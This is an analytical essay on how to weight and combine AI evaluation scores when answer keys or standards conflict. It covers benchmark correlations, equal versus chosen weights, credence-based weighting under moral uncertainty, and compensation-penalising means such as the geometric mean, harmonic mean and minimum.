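### Why weights matter little when scores move together

Suppose that the systems' scores have the same variance under every standard, and that the scores under any two standards have the same correlation, r. Let u and v be two sets of weights, each adding up to 1, and let u·v be the sum of the products of matching weights. The covariance of the two weighted averages is then proportional to u·v + r(1 − u·v), where the first part comes from each standard paired with itself and the second from each standard paired with the others. Dividing by the standard deviations of the two averages gives their correlation:

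$$\text{corr}(u,v)=\frac{r+(1-r)\,u\cdot v}{\sqrt{\big(r+(1-r)\,u\cdot u\big)\big(r+(1-r)\,v\cdot v\big)}}$$

When r is close to 1, the terms that contain the weights almost vanish. Dawes gives an example that fits the formula. If X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, even with the weights reversed.

The next table compares a 50/50 average of scores on two standards with an 80/20 average. Its last column gives the chance that two systems picked at random swap order when the weights change, assuming the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution.

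| Correlation between scores under the two standards | Correlation between the 50/50 and 80/20 averages | Pairs of systems that change order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 11% |
| 0 | 0.86 | 17% |
| −0.5 | 0.69 | 26% |

The choice of weights is hardly worth arguing about in the first row unless the top systems are nearly tied, but a quarter of all comparisons in the last row depend on it.

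With more than two standards, a single typical correlation can be misleading. For example, four standards might form two pairs, with correlations of 0.9 within each pair and 0.3 between pairs, for an average of 0.5. Weights of 40, 10, 40 and 10 per cent, which favour one member of each pair, give a result that correlates at 0.99 with the equal-weight average. If the same weights favour one pair over the other (40, 40, 10 and 10), the correlation falls to 0.92. The formula gives 0.97 in both cases because it assumes that all correlations are 0.5. Rozeboom makes a similar general point that weights tend not to matter much when there are many similar predictors, but how reliably this holds depends on how the predictors group together.

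### The common factor in benchmark scores

Scores on different AI benchmarks tend to correlate strongly. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard, in which 96 model configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks studied, from academic knowledge to paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79. If every correlation were 0.79, an average that gave one benchmark half the total weight would still correlate at about 0.98 with the equal-weight average.

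Statisticians call this pattern a common factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in many scores. Zhu's first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance, accounts for 79.4 per cent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor that explains 75 per cent across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on the same pattern. It combines 41 benchmarks by assuming that a model's expected score on each depends only on the model's general capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope (how sharply scores rise with capability). This supports using one number but not equal weights, because the index gives more weight to more informative benchmarks.

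*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares equal and fitted weights more directly, using the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 multiple-choice questions in 56 subjects. One ranking averaged the subject accuracies equally. The other came from a statistical model that gives more influence to questions that separate strong models from weak ones, and none to about a fifth of the questions. The rankings correlated at 0.958 and shared 19 of their top 20 models. The sample inflates this agreement somewhat, because 98 per cent of the models were community-made variants, mostly of a few base models.

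The common factor is also a limited guide to future systems. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in Zhu's leading factor, so much of the agreement between benchmarks reflects newer models being better at most things. Among models released at about the same time, the weights could matter more. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92 to 64 per cent once models specialised in reasoning arrived, though the two groups had only eight and four models. Rankings for some abilities also differ from the general ranking. In the study by Xie and colleagues, the correlation between the two was only 0.44 for college mathematics. In *AI Cartography*, which covers more than 4,000 models, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found a general factor alongside factors specific to each benchmark,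 and reported that progress on one benchmark can go with worse performance on another.

Nobody is sure why the common factor exists. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half the variance, and a weaker second one separates Anthropic's Claude models from the others. The Claude models were good at acting as agents and worse at vision and mathematics. The post considers two explanations for the common factor. One deep ability may lie behind all the scores, or developers may be working on many separate abilities at once. If the second explanation is right, the correlations could weaken whenever developers' priorities diverge.

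### Why agreement between tasks does not settle contested items

All this evidence concerns different tasks. A model can be good at both law and mathematics, and whatever makes it better at one may well help with the other. But when answer keys P and Q disagree on a yes-or-no question, a model can only gain a mark under one by losing it under the other.

The earlier formulas for two standards show what follows. A system that always answers scores 1 − d − e + p under P and 1 − e − p under Q, where d, e and p are again the shares of all questions that are contested, uncontested but answered wrongly, and contested but answered P's way. Since d is the same for every system, the covariance of the two scores is

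$$\text{Cov}(a_P,a_Q)=\text{Var}(e)-\text{Var}(p)$$

Scores under the two keys correlate positively if systems vary more in their number of uncontested mistakes than in how often they match P where the keys disagree. The correlation is negative if the reverse is true, and zero if the two variances are equal, as they are for W, X, Y and Z. Systems A, B and C made no uncontested mistakes and differed only in how often they matched P, so their scores under P and Q have a correlation of −1.

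A high correlation between scores under two keys may therefore mean only that some of the tested systems are weak. As systems stop making uncontested mistakes, Var(e) shrinks, and the correlation falls unless the systems also come to agree on the contested questions. The choice of weights then matters most for comparing the best systems. An evaluator arguing that the weights make little difference needs the correlation between scores under her own standards, for the systems she is comparing, and can't substitute correlations between benchmarks.

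### Two fields that average over scoring conventions

Researchers in computer vision and language processing have deliberately averaged over scoring conventions for years. An object detector, for example, draws a box around each object in a photograph. Evaluators measure the fit by dividing the area the box shares with the reference box by the total area the two boxes cover. They then need a threshold above which the box counts as correct. The PASCAL VOC challenge used 0.5, which its organisers set low because the reference boxes were themselves somewhat subjective.

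COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs that became the field's main test, instead averages a detector's score over ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Its organisers say they do this to reward detectors that locate objects more precisely. For example, a box with an overlap of 0.77 counts as correct at six of the ten thresholds, whereas under the PASCAL rule it would count the same as a perfect box.

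Redmon and Farhadi objected to COCO's ten-threshold average in their 2018 report on YOLOv3, a fast detector. YOLOv3 scored 57.9 at the 0.5 overlap threshold, close to the 59.1 of one version of a slower rival, RetinaNet, but only 33.0 against 39.1 on the average. They cited earlier evidence that people find it hard to tell an overlap of 0.3 from one of 0.5, and questioned why evaluators should care so much about precision that people barely notice. Whether they are right depends on the use. A robot arm may need a tight box, while someone counting animals in photographs probably doesn't. COCO's average is still the standard headline figure, and researchers usually print the scores at 0.50 and 0.75 beside it.

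The other case is coreference resolution, which means working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. Researchers had several ways of scoring it. MUC counts correct links between expressions, B-cubed scores each expression separately, and CEAF matches whole groups of expressions to the people or things they refer to. The organisers of the 2011 CoNLL shared task, a competition between research teams, needed one number to pick a winner. They consulted other researchers but found no consensus. They said a weighted average might suit a particular application, but they had none in mind, so they took the unweighted mean of the three scores.

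Moosavi and Strube replied in 2016 that averaging three unreliable metrics can't be expected to produce a reliable one, and proposed a new metric instead. Their objection is strong if the metrics share a flaw, because averaging can cancel errors that point in different directions but not an error common to all three. The CRAC shared tasks on multilingual coreference, which began in 2022, still based their rankings on the mean, and papers commonly report the three component scores as well.

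Both averages have served as stable public measures, which is much of what their organisers wanted. Neither involves contested items, though. A perfectly placed box passes all ten COCO thresholds, and a perfect set of groups scores 100 on all three coreference metrics. A system can get a top score on either without choosing between rival answers, so these precedents support averaging over degrees of strictness or aspects of quality more than averaging over rival answers.

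### Indifference depends on how the standards are grouped

COCO's equal weights also depend on which thresholds are on the list. Ten equally weighted thresholds starting at 0.30 would have given loose boxes more credit. The principle of indifference has the same problem. It is attractive here because if an evaluator is unsure what weight P deserves against Q, and is as likely to err in one direction as in the other, her expected weight for P is one-half. But she can only calculate this once she has settled what the alternatives are.

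*MOREBENCH* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, includes a set of 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five ethical frameworks: Kantian deontology, Bentham's act utilitarianism, Aristotelian virtue ethics, Scanlon's contractualism and Gauthier's contractarianism. The last two base morality on agreement. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, while Gauthier derives moral rules from what rational, self-interested people would accept in a bargain.

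If an evaluator weights the five frameworks equally, the two contract theories together get two-fifths of the weight. If she treats them as one family among four, they get a quarter. She could also divide the list into theories that judge acts only by their consequences and theories that don't. The one framework in the first group would then get half the weight, and the other four would share the rest.

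| Grouping | Utilitarianism | The two contract theories together |
|---|---|---|
| Five frameworks | 20% | 40% |
| Four families | 25% | 25% |
| Consequences only, or not | 50% | 25% |

In the last row, the four remaining frameworks are assumed to share their half of the weight equally. Each row applies the principle of indifference to a reasonable list, but utilitarianism's weight varies from a fifth to a half.

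A defender of equal weights can reply that evaluators should adopt a customary list and publish it before the test, which would stop them from picking the grouping that favours a particular system. But the claim that nobody can justify ranking the theories no longer supports one set of weights over another, because all three rows are consistent with it. To choose among the rows, an evaluator must decide whether Scanlon and Gauthier offer two theories or two versions of one, which is a question in moral philosophy.

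## The case for choosing the weights openly

An evaluator who weights every standard on her list equally has still taken a position on whether Scanlon and Gauthier offer one theory or two. Some researchers conclude that she should choose the weights deliberately, publish them and give her reasons. She could base the weights on how people will use the system, how much society would gain from better answers, or how likely each standard is to be correct.

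### Declaring the trade-off

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, compare two replies to someone asking how to get to campus. One describes walking and taking the bus, with costs. The other recommends a single option in a few words. The first reply passes two of the rubric's four criteria (naming two options and mentioning cost), and the second passes the other two (choosing one option and using at most 12 words). If the first two criteria get 35 per cent of the weight each and the other two get 15 per cent each, the first reply wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights makes the second reply win by the same margin, and equal weights produce a tie. The rubric gives no reason to prefer any of these results, so Pan and colleagues treat equal weighting as an extra premise that the evaluator should declare.

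Language models used as judges often assume weights without stating them. Pan and colleagues gave six open models the exact results of comparing two replies on five criteria, and told them to withhold a verdict if each reply was better on at least one criterion. The models still picked a winner in 9 to 81 per cent of those cases. In 577 cases a model picked the same reply after the researchers swapped the order, and that reply always won on more criteria. Equal weights would give the same verdicts, although the instructions had banned majority voting.

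Instead of defending one exact set of weights, an evaluator can publish all the sets she considers reasonable and name a winner only when the same system wins under every one of them. Suppose she thinks P deserves between 30 and 70 per cent of the weight. Of the earlier systems W, X, Y and Z, W comes first and Z last throughout that range. X beats Y only if P has more than 43 per cent, so she declares no winner between those two.

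Narrower ranges of weights settle more comparisons, but the added verdicts may be less reliable. In one set of human ratings, Pan and colleagues found that partial assumptions about the weights settled 2.5 percentage points more comparisons than dominance alone. These extra verdicts contradicted the raters' overall preferences 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent for verdicts based on dominance.

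### Weights from the intended use

Suppose a company sells one diagnostic system to clinics in two countries, and 70 per cent of the patients attend clinics that use the NICE criteria, Q. With weights of 30 per cent for P and 70 per cent for Q, System A scores 86 and System B scores 94. These scores are the percentages of patients whom each system would label correctly by the criteria used at the patient's clinic, provided that the patients in both countries resemble the test cases. If every clinic used the NICE criteria, Q would get all the weight.

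Most uses don't supply such exact proportions. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a scheme for rating language models in finance, scores them from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions and publishes default weights for each class of work. These defaults draw on practitioners' experience rather than data, and users are supposed to adjust them. The scheme's headline score uses equal weights, for simplicity and because the gap between the leading models and an open-weight baseline is too large for any plausible weights to reverse. This is consistent with choosing weights openly, since it gives readers a reason they can check.

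Another option is to have a language model set the weights. The method in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) has a model compare the importance of every pair of criteria in a rubric, and converts its answers into weights. These weights predicted which of two replies people preferred up to 5.79 per cent better than uniform weights did. However, the researchers warn that the model may not know enough to weight criteria in specialised fields such as healthcare. They were also able to check the weights against people's preferences. Dawes's studies had a similar kind of outcome to check against, but rival answer keys usually don't.

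### Weights from social value

A benchmark also affects what developers work on. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) use a model from economics to find the weights that would do the most good once developers respond to them. In the model, a designer publishes weights for the items in a benchmark, and a laboratory then decides how much effort to put into each way of improving its system.

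| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y | The system's scores on the m items |
| a | The laboratory's effort on each of n activities, such as training on more text |
| A | How much each activity raises the expected score on each item |
| C | The cost of effort, so that the total cost is ½aᵀCa |
| S | The noise covariance: how much each score varies by chance, and how far the scores vary together |
| r | The laboratory's aversion to risk |
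| w | The value to society of a point on each item |
| v | The published weights |
| M | AC⁻¹Aᵀ, or improvability: how much expected scores rise when the designer raises the weights |

The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so vᵀy is the weighted sum of the scores. The scores themselves are Aa plus random noise. The laboratory wants a high expected score but dislikes cost and risk, so it chooses its effort to maximise

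$$v^{\top}Aa-\tfrac12 a^{\top}Ca-\tfrac r2 v^{\top}Sv$$

Its best choice is a = C⁻¹Aᵀv, which leads to expected scores of Mv. The designer can predict this response. She therefore chooses v to maximise the social value of those scores, minus the laboratory's costs and the burden of risk:

$$w^{\top}Mv-\tfrac12 v^{\top}Mv-\tfrac r2 v^{\top}Sv$$

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives (M + rS)v = Mw, so the best weights are

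$$v^{*}=(M+rS)^{-1}Mw$$

If there is only one item, M and S are single numbers, x and s, and the formula becomes v = xw/(x + rs). If w and r are both 1, an item that is easy to improve and has a stable score (x = 4, s = 1) has a best weight of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. An item with the same social value that is hard to improve and has a noisy score (x = 1, s = 4) has a best weight of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

If no activity improves both items and their noise is unrelated, a benchmark containing both should use these same weights. One item then counts four times as much as the other, although society values them equally. The total benefit, net of cost and risk, is 1.7, compared with 1.25 under the best equal weights, which are 0.5 for each item.

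The best weights differ from the social values only because the scores are noisy and the laboratory is averse to risk. If the laboratory were indifferent to risk, r would be zero and the best weight on each item would equal its social value, however hard the item was to improve. A large weight on a noisy item exposes a risk-averse laboratory to chance without inducing much useful work.

When the same activity improves several items, even an item of no value in itself can deserve weight, because it is another noisy measure of the same effort. Suppose two items each have an improvability of 1 and independent noise of 1, the entry of M that links them is 0.9, and r is 1. If only the first has social value, with w = 1, the best weights are about 0.37 for the first and 0.28 for the second.

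However, the advice about noise depends on the laboratory's incentives. Haupt and colleagues extend the model to two laboratories competing for a prize. The formula has the same form, but r is replaced by a constant that is negative when the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes is large. Noisier items should then get more weight, other things being equal, because noise weakens incentives that are already too strong.

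### An audit of benchmark questions

Haupt and colleagues applied these ideas to OLMES, a collection of multiple-choice tests on subjects such as science, common sense and mathematics. They estimated rough measures of value, improvability and noise for individual questions, but didn't calculate v*.

For social value, they used a survey of 1,500 workers on which tasks they wanted AI to take over and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. A language model listed the five work activities that each question drew on most. For improvability, they used EvoLM, a family of small models that differ in how much of each kind of training they received, and estimated the cost of each kind in dollars. For noise, they compared eight training runs of an even smaller model, identical except for their random starting conditions.

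The audit had four main findings:

- Few questions drew on work that workers wanted AI to improve. When the researchers treated AI as a replacement for the worker, only 6 per cent of the weighted links between questions and activities went to activities where workers welcomed both automation and assistance.
- In a sample of 317 questions, some general-knowledge question dominated each of the 52 mathematics questions on the two measures of worker welfare.
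- Fine-tuning on worked examples was the cheapest way to improve half of the questions. More pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, was cheapest for only 14 per cent, and the median cost of improving these was 29 times as high.
- HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, was about three times as noisy as the exam-style questions of MMLU, after adjustment for difficulty.

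The second finding depends most directly on whose interests count. Haupt and colleagues call their measure of value "pro-worker" and acknowledge that it leaves out consumers, students, scientific users and safety, among other things. An evaluator who wanted AI to speed up scientific research could reasonably value the mathematics questions far more.

Even within the pro-worker approach, the results depend on further choices. When the researchers used a different language model to link questions to activities, the new value rankings correlated with the originals at only 0.67 for automation and 0.50 for assistance. Weighting the five activities equally, rather than giving the most relevant one the most weight, reduced the correlation for automation to 0.33. However, the general-knowledge questions still dominated the mathematics ones when two people linked a sample of 28 questions by hand.

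All of EvoLM's fine-tuning examples are mathematics problems, so the audit's estimate of $385 for a 10 per cent improvement on a question about dog tricks is the price of adding more mathematics problems. The same improvement might cost less with relevant examples.

The model and the audit are both about items, but the algebra also works if y is a list of accuracies under different standards. An evaluator weighting standards should therefore consider how developers will respond to her weights, and whether one standard's marking is noisier than another's.

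In the model, effort rises smoothly with the weight, but the response to contested questions would not. Training a system to follow one guideline instead of another may take very little effort, and P's answer scores higher than Q's on every contested question as soon as P has more than half the weight. With weights of 51 and 49 per cent, a laboratory that wanted the highest average would give P's answer to all 20 contested questions rather than to about half of them. Using the formula also requires w, the value of matching each standard, which supporters of P and Q disagree about.

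### Weights from credence

When the standards are rival answers to the same question, as moral theories are, an evaluator can weight each by her credence in it, which is how likely she thinks it is to be correct. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a similar idea for people who have to act without knowing which theory is right. Each theory t gives an action a a level of choiceworthiness, t(a), which represents the strength of the reasons for choosing it. If c(t) is the person's credence in the theory, the expected choiceworthiness of the action is

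$$\sum_t c(t)\,t(a)$$

MacAskill and colleagues argue that the person should choose the action with the highest sum, provided the theories' values are quantities on a common scale.

Weighting accuracies by credence is not the same thing. MacAskill and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a doctor thinks her patient is equally likely to have condition A or condition C. Drug A completely cures condition A but kills a patient with condition C, and drug C does the reverse. Drug B almost completely cures either condition. If there are two answer keys, one for each condition, and each lists only the best drug, then drugs A and C each match one key and earn half a mark, while drug B, the sensible choice, matches neither and earns nothing.

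The doctor is uncertain about a fact, but MacAskill and colleagues argue for treating moral uncertainty the same way. They reject the rule of choosing the option most likely to be right. Credence-weighted accuracy rewards following that rule, because an answer's score is the combined credence of the standards that endorse it. To credit drug B properly, the evaluator would have to rate how good or bad each answer is under each standard.

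Combining such ratings requires a common scale. Suppose she gives utilitarianism a credence of 0.6 and deontology 0.4. In the footbridge dilemma, the utilitarian rating for pushing the man is 4 points higher than for leaving him, and the deontological rating is 5 points lower. Weighted by credence, that gives 2.4 points for pushing and 2.0 against, so pushing comes out ahead. If she doubles every deontological rating, the points against rise to 4.0 and leaving him comes out ahead. But the doubled ratings represent the same deontological view, since they preserve how all actions compare with one another.

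MacAskill and colleagues accept that some theories have no common scale. For theories that only rank actions, they use the Borda count, a voting method that awards points by rank. For theories that assign quantities but share no common unit, they rescale the values to equal variance. Marking answers right or wrong avoids the calculation but assumes that every question matters equally under every theory.

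Credence can also vary with the situation. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine a firefighting robot that can save either a store of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. The robot starts with credences of 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. It has little time to predict how many lives the insulin would save, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the utilitarian credence for that option by 0.1. This gives 0.06 and 0.4, which become 0.13 and 0.87 when rescaled to add up to 1. The credences for saving the patient stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

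Using different credences for different options can reverse a unanimous verdict. In another version of the case, Szabo and Modgil use two kinds of utilitarianism. One rates the insulin at 1 and the patient at 0, and the other rates them at 4 and 3. Both favour the insulin, yet after the adjustment it scores 2.2 and the patient scores 2.61. They don't consider this reversal a flaw, and they compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined. However, the patient wins only because the adjustment gives the theory with the larger numbers more weight for that option, which isn't obviously a reason to save him.

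A benchmark with different weights for each question can produce a similar reversal. For example, an evaluator might trust Q more on the second of three questions and P more on the third.

| Question | Weight of P | Weight of Q | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uncontested) | 50% | 50% | Correct | Wrong |
| 2 (contested) | 10% | 90% | P's answer | Q's answer |
| 3 (contested) | 90% | 10% | Q's answer | P's answer |

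D gets two questions right under each standard and E gets only one, so D dominates E. But D earns 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 weighted marks and E earns 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. E's lead is reasonable if the evaluator has good reason to trust different standards on different questions, but she has to justify the weights for each question. If she used the same positive weights on every question, a dominated system could never come out ahead.

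With annotators, expertise can serve as a rough substitute for credence. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026), which uses simulated reviewers to rate user interfaces, gives more weight to reviewers who have more expertise or better represent the intended users. Each reviewer's weight is proportional to 1 + λₑe + λᵣr, where e and r are scores from 0 to 1 for expertise and representativeness. If λₑ and λᵣ are both 1, a reviewer who scores 1 on both measures gets three times the weight of one who scores 0 on both. The designers chose this form so that experts would count for more but other reviewers would still count.

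### Who should choose

One answer is to let each user choose the weights. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare replies from two language models. About 30 per cent of the prompts concerned software and AI, so the overall ranking reflects developers' interests more than many other people's. The model MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics.

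Jung and colleagues built an interface in which users select and weight prompt categories, and the ranking changes to match. The interface also shows each model's win rate in each category, so users can see the results behind the ranking. Ten people with experience of AI models tried it. One of them, who was choosing a model for mathematics teaching, gave less weight to comparing decimals because students could probably manage that themselves. Another dismissed a 100 per cent win rate because it came from too few votes.

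The categories are tasks, but the same design would work for reference standards. Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow aims, an incomplete understanding or their organisation's biases. Letting users set their own weights also can't produce a single public ranking, because each user may get a different one.

Designers of a shared ranking can ask the people affected which metrics matter most. *WebCoderBench* (2026), a test of how well models build web applications, had participants rank its metrics by importance and turned the rankings into weights with a Borda count. This method captures the order of users' priorities but not their strength. If everyone ranks three metrics in the same order and the points are 3, 2 and 1, the top metric gets half the weight, whether people consider it slightly or much more important than the others. The test also rescales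 each metric by its spread before averaging, which changes the effective weights.

Conjoint analysis, a technique from market research, measures the strength of people's preferences. It presents people with options that differ in several ways, such as a faster system that makes more errors, and infers from their responses how much of one quality they would give up for another. In *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, Waggoner (2026) proposes using these trade-offs as benchmark weights and updating them as preferences change. The proposal is only theoretical so far. Waggoner would also measure a metric's importance by adding up the values people place on its different levels. Under one common convention in conjoint analysis, those values always add up to zero, so a designer would need another measure, such as the difference between the values of the best and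 worst levels.

Someone still has to decide how much each group's preferences count. Waggoner's formula multiplies each group's preferences by an importance weight, which might reflect population or institutional authority. In *The Last Vote* (2025), a proposal for governing language models, seven groups each suggest weights, and a formula gives more influence to groups with greater expertise or more at stake. But someone also has to choose that formula's multipliers for expertise and impact.

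Giving the groups equal influence raises the same problem as with moral theories, since technical experts and academic researchers could count as two groups or one. Consultation can make the weights more legitimate, especially if the people affected accept the procedure beforehand, but someone still has to set them.

### Manipulation and hidden differences

An analyst can manipulate the weights even if she announces them before the test, because she may already know roughly how the leading systems behave. If she wants Y to beat X, she only has to find a plausible argument for giving P less than 43 per cent of the weight. Developers can also choose the benchmarks whose weights favour them, and Haupt and colleagues leave open what happens when they do.

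People consulted about the weights may also exaggerate. Suppose the evaluator averages two proposals for P's weight, and one person wants 60 per cent while the other asks for 50. The first can get what she wants by asking for 70. With an odd number of proposals for a single weight, taking the median removes this incentive, because exaggerating can't bring the median closer to the weight a person wants.

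A further safeguard is to publish the ranking under other weights. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking tasks, weights its criteria 1, 3, 5 or 10 according to professional judgement. Its developers recalculated the ranking with several alternatives, including the squares of those weights, and also tripled the weight of each category in turn. GPT-5.4 came first every time, so its lead does not depend on which of these weightings is used.

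Even with well-chosen weights, an average doesn't show which standard a system follows. Suppose the evaluator gives P 60 per cent of the weight and Q 40. System C scores 90 under each standard, so it still averages 90. A second system gives P's answer to every contested question and gets two uncontested ones wrong. It scores 98 under P and 78 under Q, so it also averages 90. A clinic using the NICE criteria would get 12 more wrong diagnoses per hundred test cases from the second system than from C, but it couldn't tell the two apart by their averages, even if it knew the weights.

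## The case for a different combining rule

Changing the weights would not help that clinic, because any weighted average lets a high score under one standard make up for a low score under another, a property statisticians call compensation. Evaluators who object to compensation but still want a single result can instead use the lowest score, a mean that penalises uneven scores, or a comparison of ranks.

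### How an average can mask a failure

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that in a weighted average, other scores can compensate for a lower critical score. For any weighted average of two or more scores between 0 and 1, with positive weights that add up to 1, and for any choice of critical score, there are two possible systems where one has the higher average and the other has the higher critical score.

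In the proof, the first system has a critical score of 0 and scores 1 on everything else. If the critical score has weight w, this system averages 1 − w. The second system scores b on everything, so it averages b. If b is above 0 and below 1 − w, the first system has the higher average but the lower critical score. For example, if reading amounts of money correctly has 20 per cent of the weight, a program that gets every amount wrong and everything else right averages 80 per cent, which beats a program that scores 79 per cent on everything.

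Standards P and Q agree on 80 of 100 questions, so a system can't score 100 under one and 0 under the other, but an average can still mask a smaller gap. System A averages 90 and scores 80 under Q. A copy of System B that gets one uncontested question wrong averages 89 and scores 99 under Q. System A has the higher average even though it scores 19 points lower under Q. With two equally weighted standards, the masked gap is always smaller than the share of contested questions, here 20 points.

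Lonkar objects to composite scores only as a way to decide whether a system is safe to use. The paper proposes acceptance gates, which are maximum error rates for critical items such as amounts, account identifiers and minus signs. A system must pass every gate and reach a minimum average. Each gate applies to the upper confidence limit of the error rate, so a small test may not be enough. An evaluator who finds no errors in 100 independent cases can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 3 per cent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 2,995 cases without an error.

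Other formulas can also hide a low score on the critical measure. Ranking by the minimum, for example, places a system that scores 50 on both of two measures above one that scores 100 on the critical measure and 40 on the other. But a minimum of 80 guarantees that every score is at least 80, whereas an average of 80 over five measures can include a 0.

### Means that penalise imbalance

Many of the alternatives belong to one family, the generalised mean, which da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, use to compare ways of building country indices. For scores x₁ to xₖ, with weights w₁ to wₖ that add up to 1, it is

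$$M_p=\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,x_j^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The number p controls how much a high score can make up for a low one. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which for two equally weighted scores is the square root of their product. At p = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

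| Rule | A (100 and 80) | B (80 and 100) | C (90 and 90) | Points under P worth one point under Q, at A's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90 | 90 | 90 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90 | 1.25 |
| Harmonic mean | 88.9 | 88.9 | 90 | 1.56 |
| Minimum | 80 | 80 | 90 | No number is enough |

All three alternatives rank C first, but they differ in how much C gains from having balanced scores. Under the geometric mean, a single uncontested mistake would lower C's score to 89 and put it behind A. Under the minimum, C could make nine such mistakes and still beat A by 81 to 80.

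The Mazziotta–Pareto index, which the Italian statisticians Matteo Mazziotta and Adriano Pareto designed for social statistics, subtracts an explicit penalty for unevenness. If M is the mean of a system's scores and S is their standard deviation, the index is

$$M-\frac{S^2}{M}$$

A has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 10, so its penalty is 100/90, or 1.1 points, and its result is 88.9. C has no penalty. With only two scores, this formula always gives the harmonic mean.

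In practice, the index first puts the scores on a common scale, which affects the penalty. *Modelling Territorial Dynamics through Statistical Mechanics* (2025) describes the original version, which rescales each indicator to a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 across the places compared. If this version were applied to AI systems, each system's result would depend on which other systems were tested. The adjusted version avoids this by using fixed limits and a scale from 70 to 130. But if those limits are accuracies of 0 and 100, A's penalty shrinks to about half a point of accuracy.

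With more than two standards, skipping the rescaling can cause a worse problem, in which improving one score lowers the result. Suppose a system scores 80, 20 and 20. Its mean is 40 and its penalty is 20, so its result is 20. If the first score rises to 100 and the others stay the same, the penalty grows more than the mean and the result falls to 16.2. On the scale from 70 to 130, the same improvement raises the result.

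The harmonic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum often produce nearly the same ranking as the arithmetic mean. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how well language models handle long texts, takes the harmonic mean of three category scores. A model with scores of 90, 90 and 30 gets 54 instead of an average of 70. (The paper prints 50.6, but its formula gives 54.) But across 26 models, the ranking from the arithmetic mean had a correlation of at least 0.995 with the ranking from the harmonic mean and at least 0.945 with the ranking from the minimum. In the ten invented countries that da Silva Vieira and colleagues used to compare 17 methods, the geometric mean and the minimum had rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.88 with the arithmetic mean. The differences mainly affected countries with very uneven scores.

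Very uneven scores can also make the result depend on a technical detail. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) recalculated a published measure of general intelligence that averages scores for ten abilities. GPT-5 scored 58 per cent under the arithmetic mean, 16 under the geometric mean and 0 under the harmonic mean, because it scored zero on storing long-term memories. The geometric mean would also have been zero if Fourati had not replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. Making that number 1,000 times larger would roughly double the 16 per cent. Fourati's own measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24 per cent, but this result depends on the choice of those two limits instead.

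### What balance is worth when answer keys conflict

Penalising imbalance makes sense when people need several things together. Fourati argues that a system with no long-term memory isn't generally intelligent, however good it is at mathematics. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues similarly assume that income can't fully make up for poor health.

Rival answer keys are different, because a clinic normally follows one set of diagnostic criteria. Ranking systems by their minimum score puts C first, although C is wrong about ten patients in 100 at any clinic, while either A or B is right about all of them, depending on the criteria. Tossing a coin for each contested patient would do about as well as C. Using the minimum is reasonable if a buyer doesn't know which criteria will apply and wants the best guarantee, or if every standard has to be satisfied at once. A clinic that has already chosen its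 criteria doesn't need to combine the scores.

Taking the minimum also lets one eccentric standard lower the score by itself. Suppose the evaluator adds a standard, T, that differs from the shared answer of P and Q on 30 of the 80 questions where they agree, and matches P on the 20 where they disagree.

| System | Under P | Under Q | Under T | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 83.3 |
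| B | 80 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 76.7 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 60 | 60 | 80.0 |

Every minimum is now the score under T, so P and Q have no influence on the result. Worse, A could raise its minimum to 75 by switching to T's answer on five questions where that answer is wrong under both P and Q, even though this would lower its average to 81.7. If T's disagreement with P and Q is carefully considered, its veto may be worth having, but the minimum gives the same power to a standard with mistakes in it.

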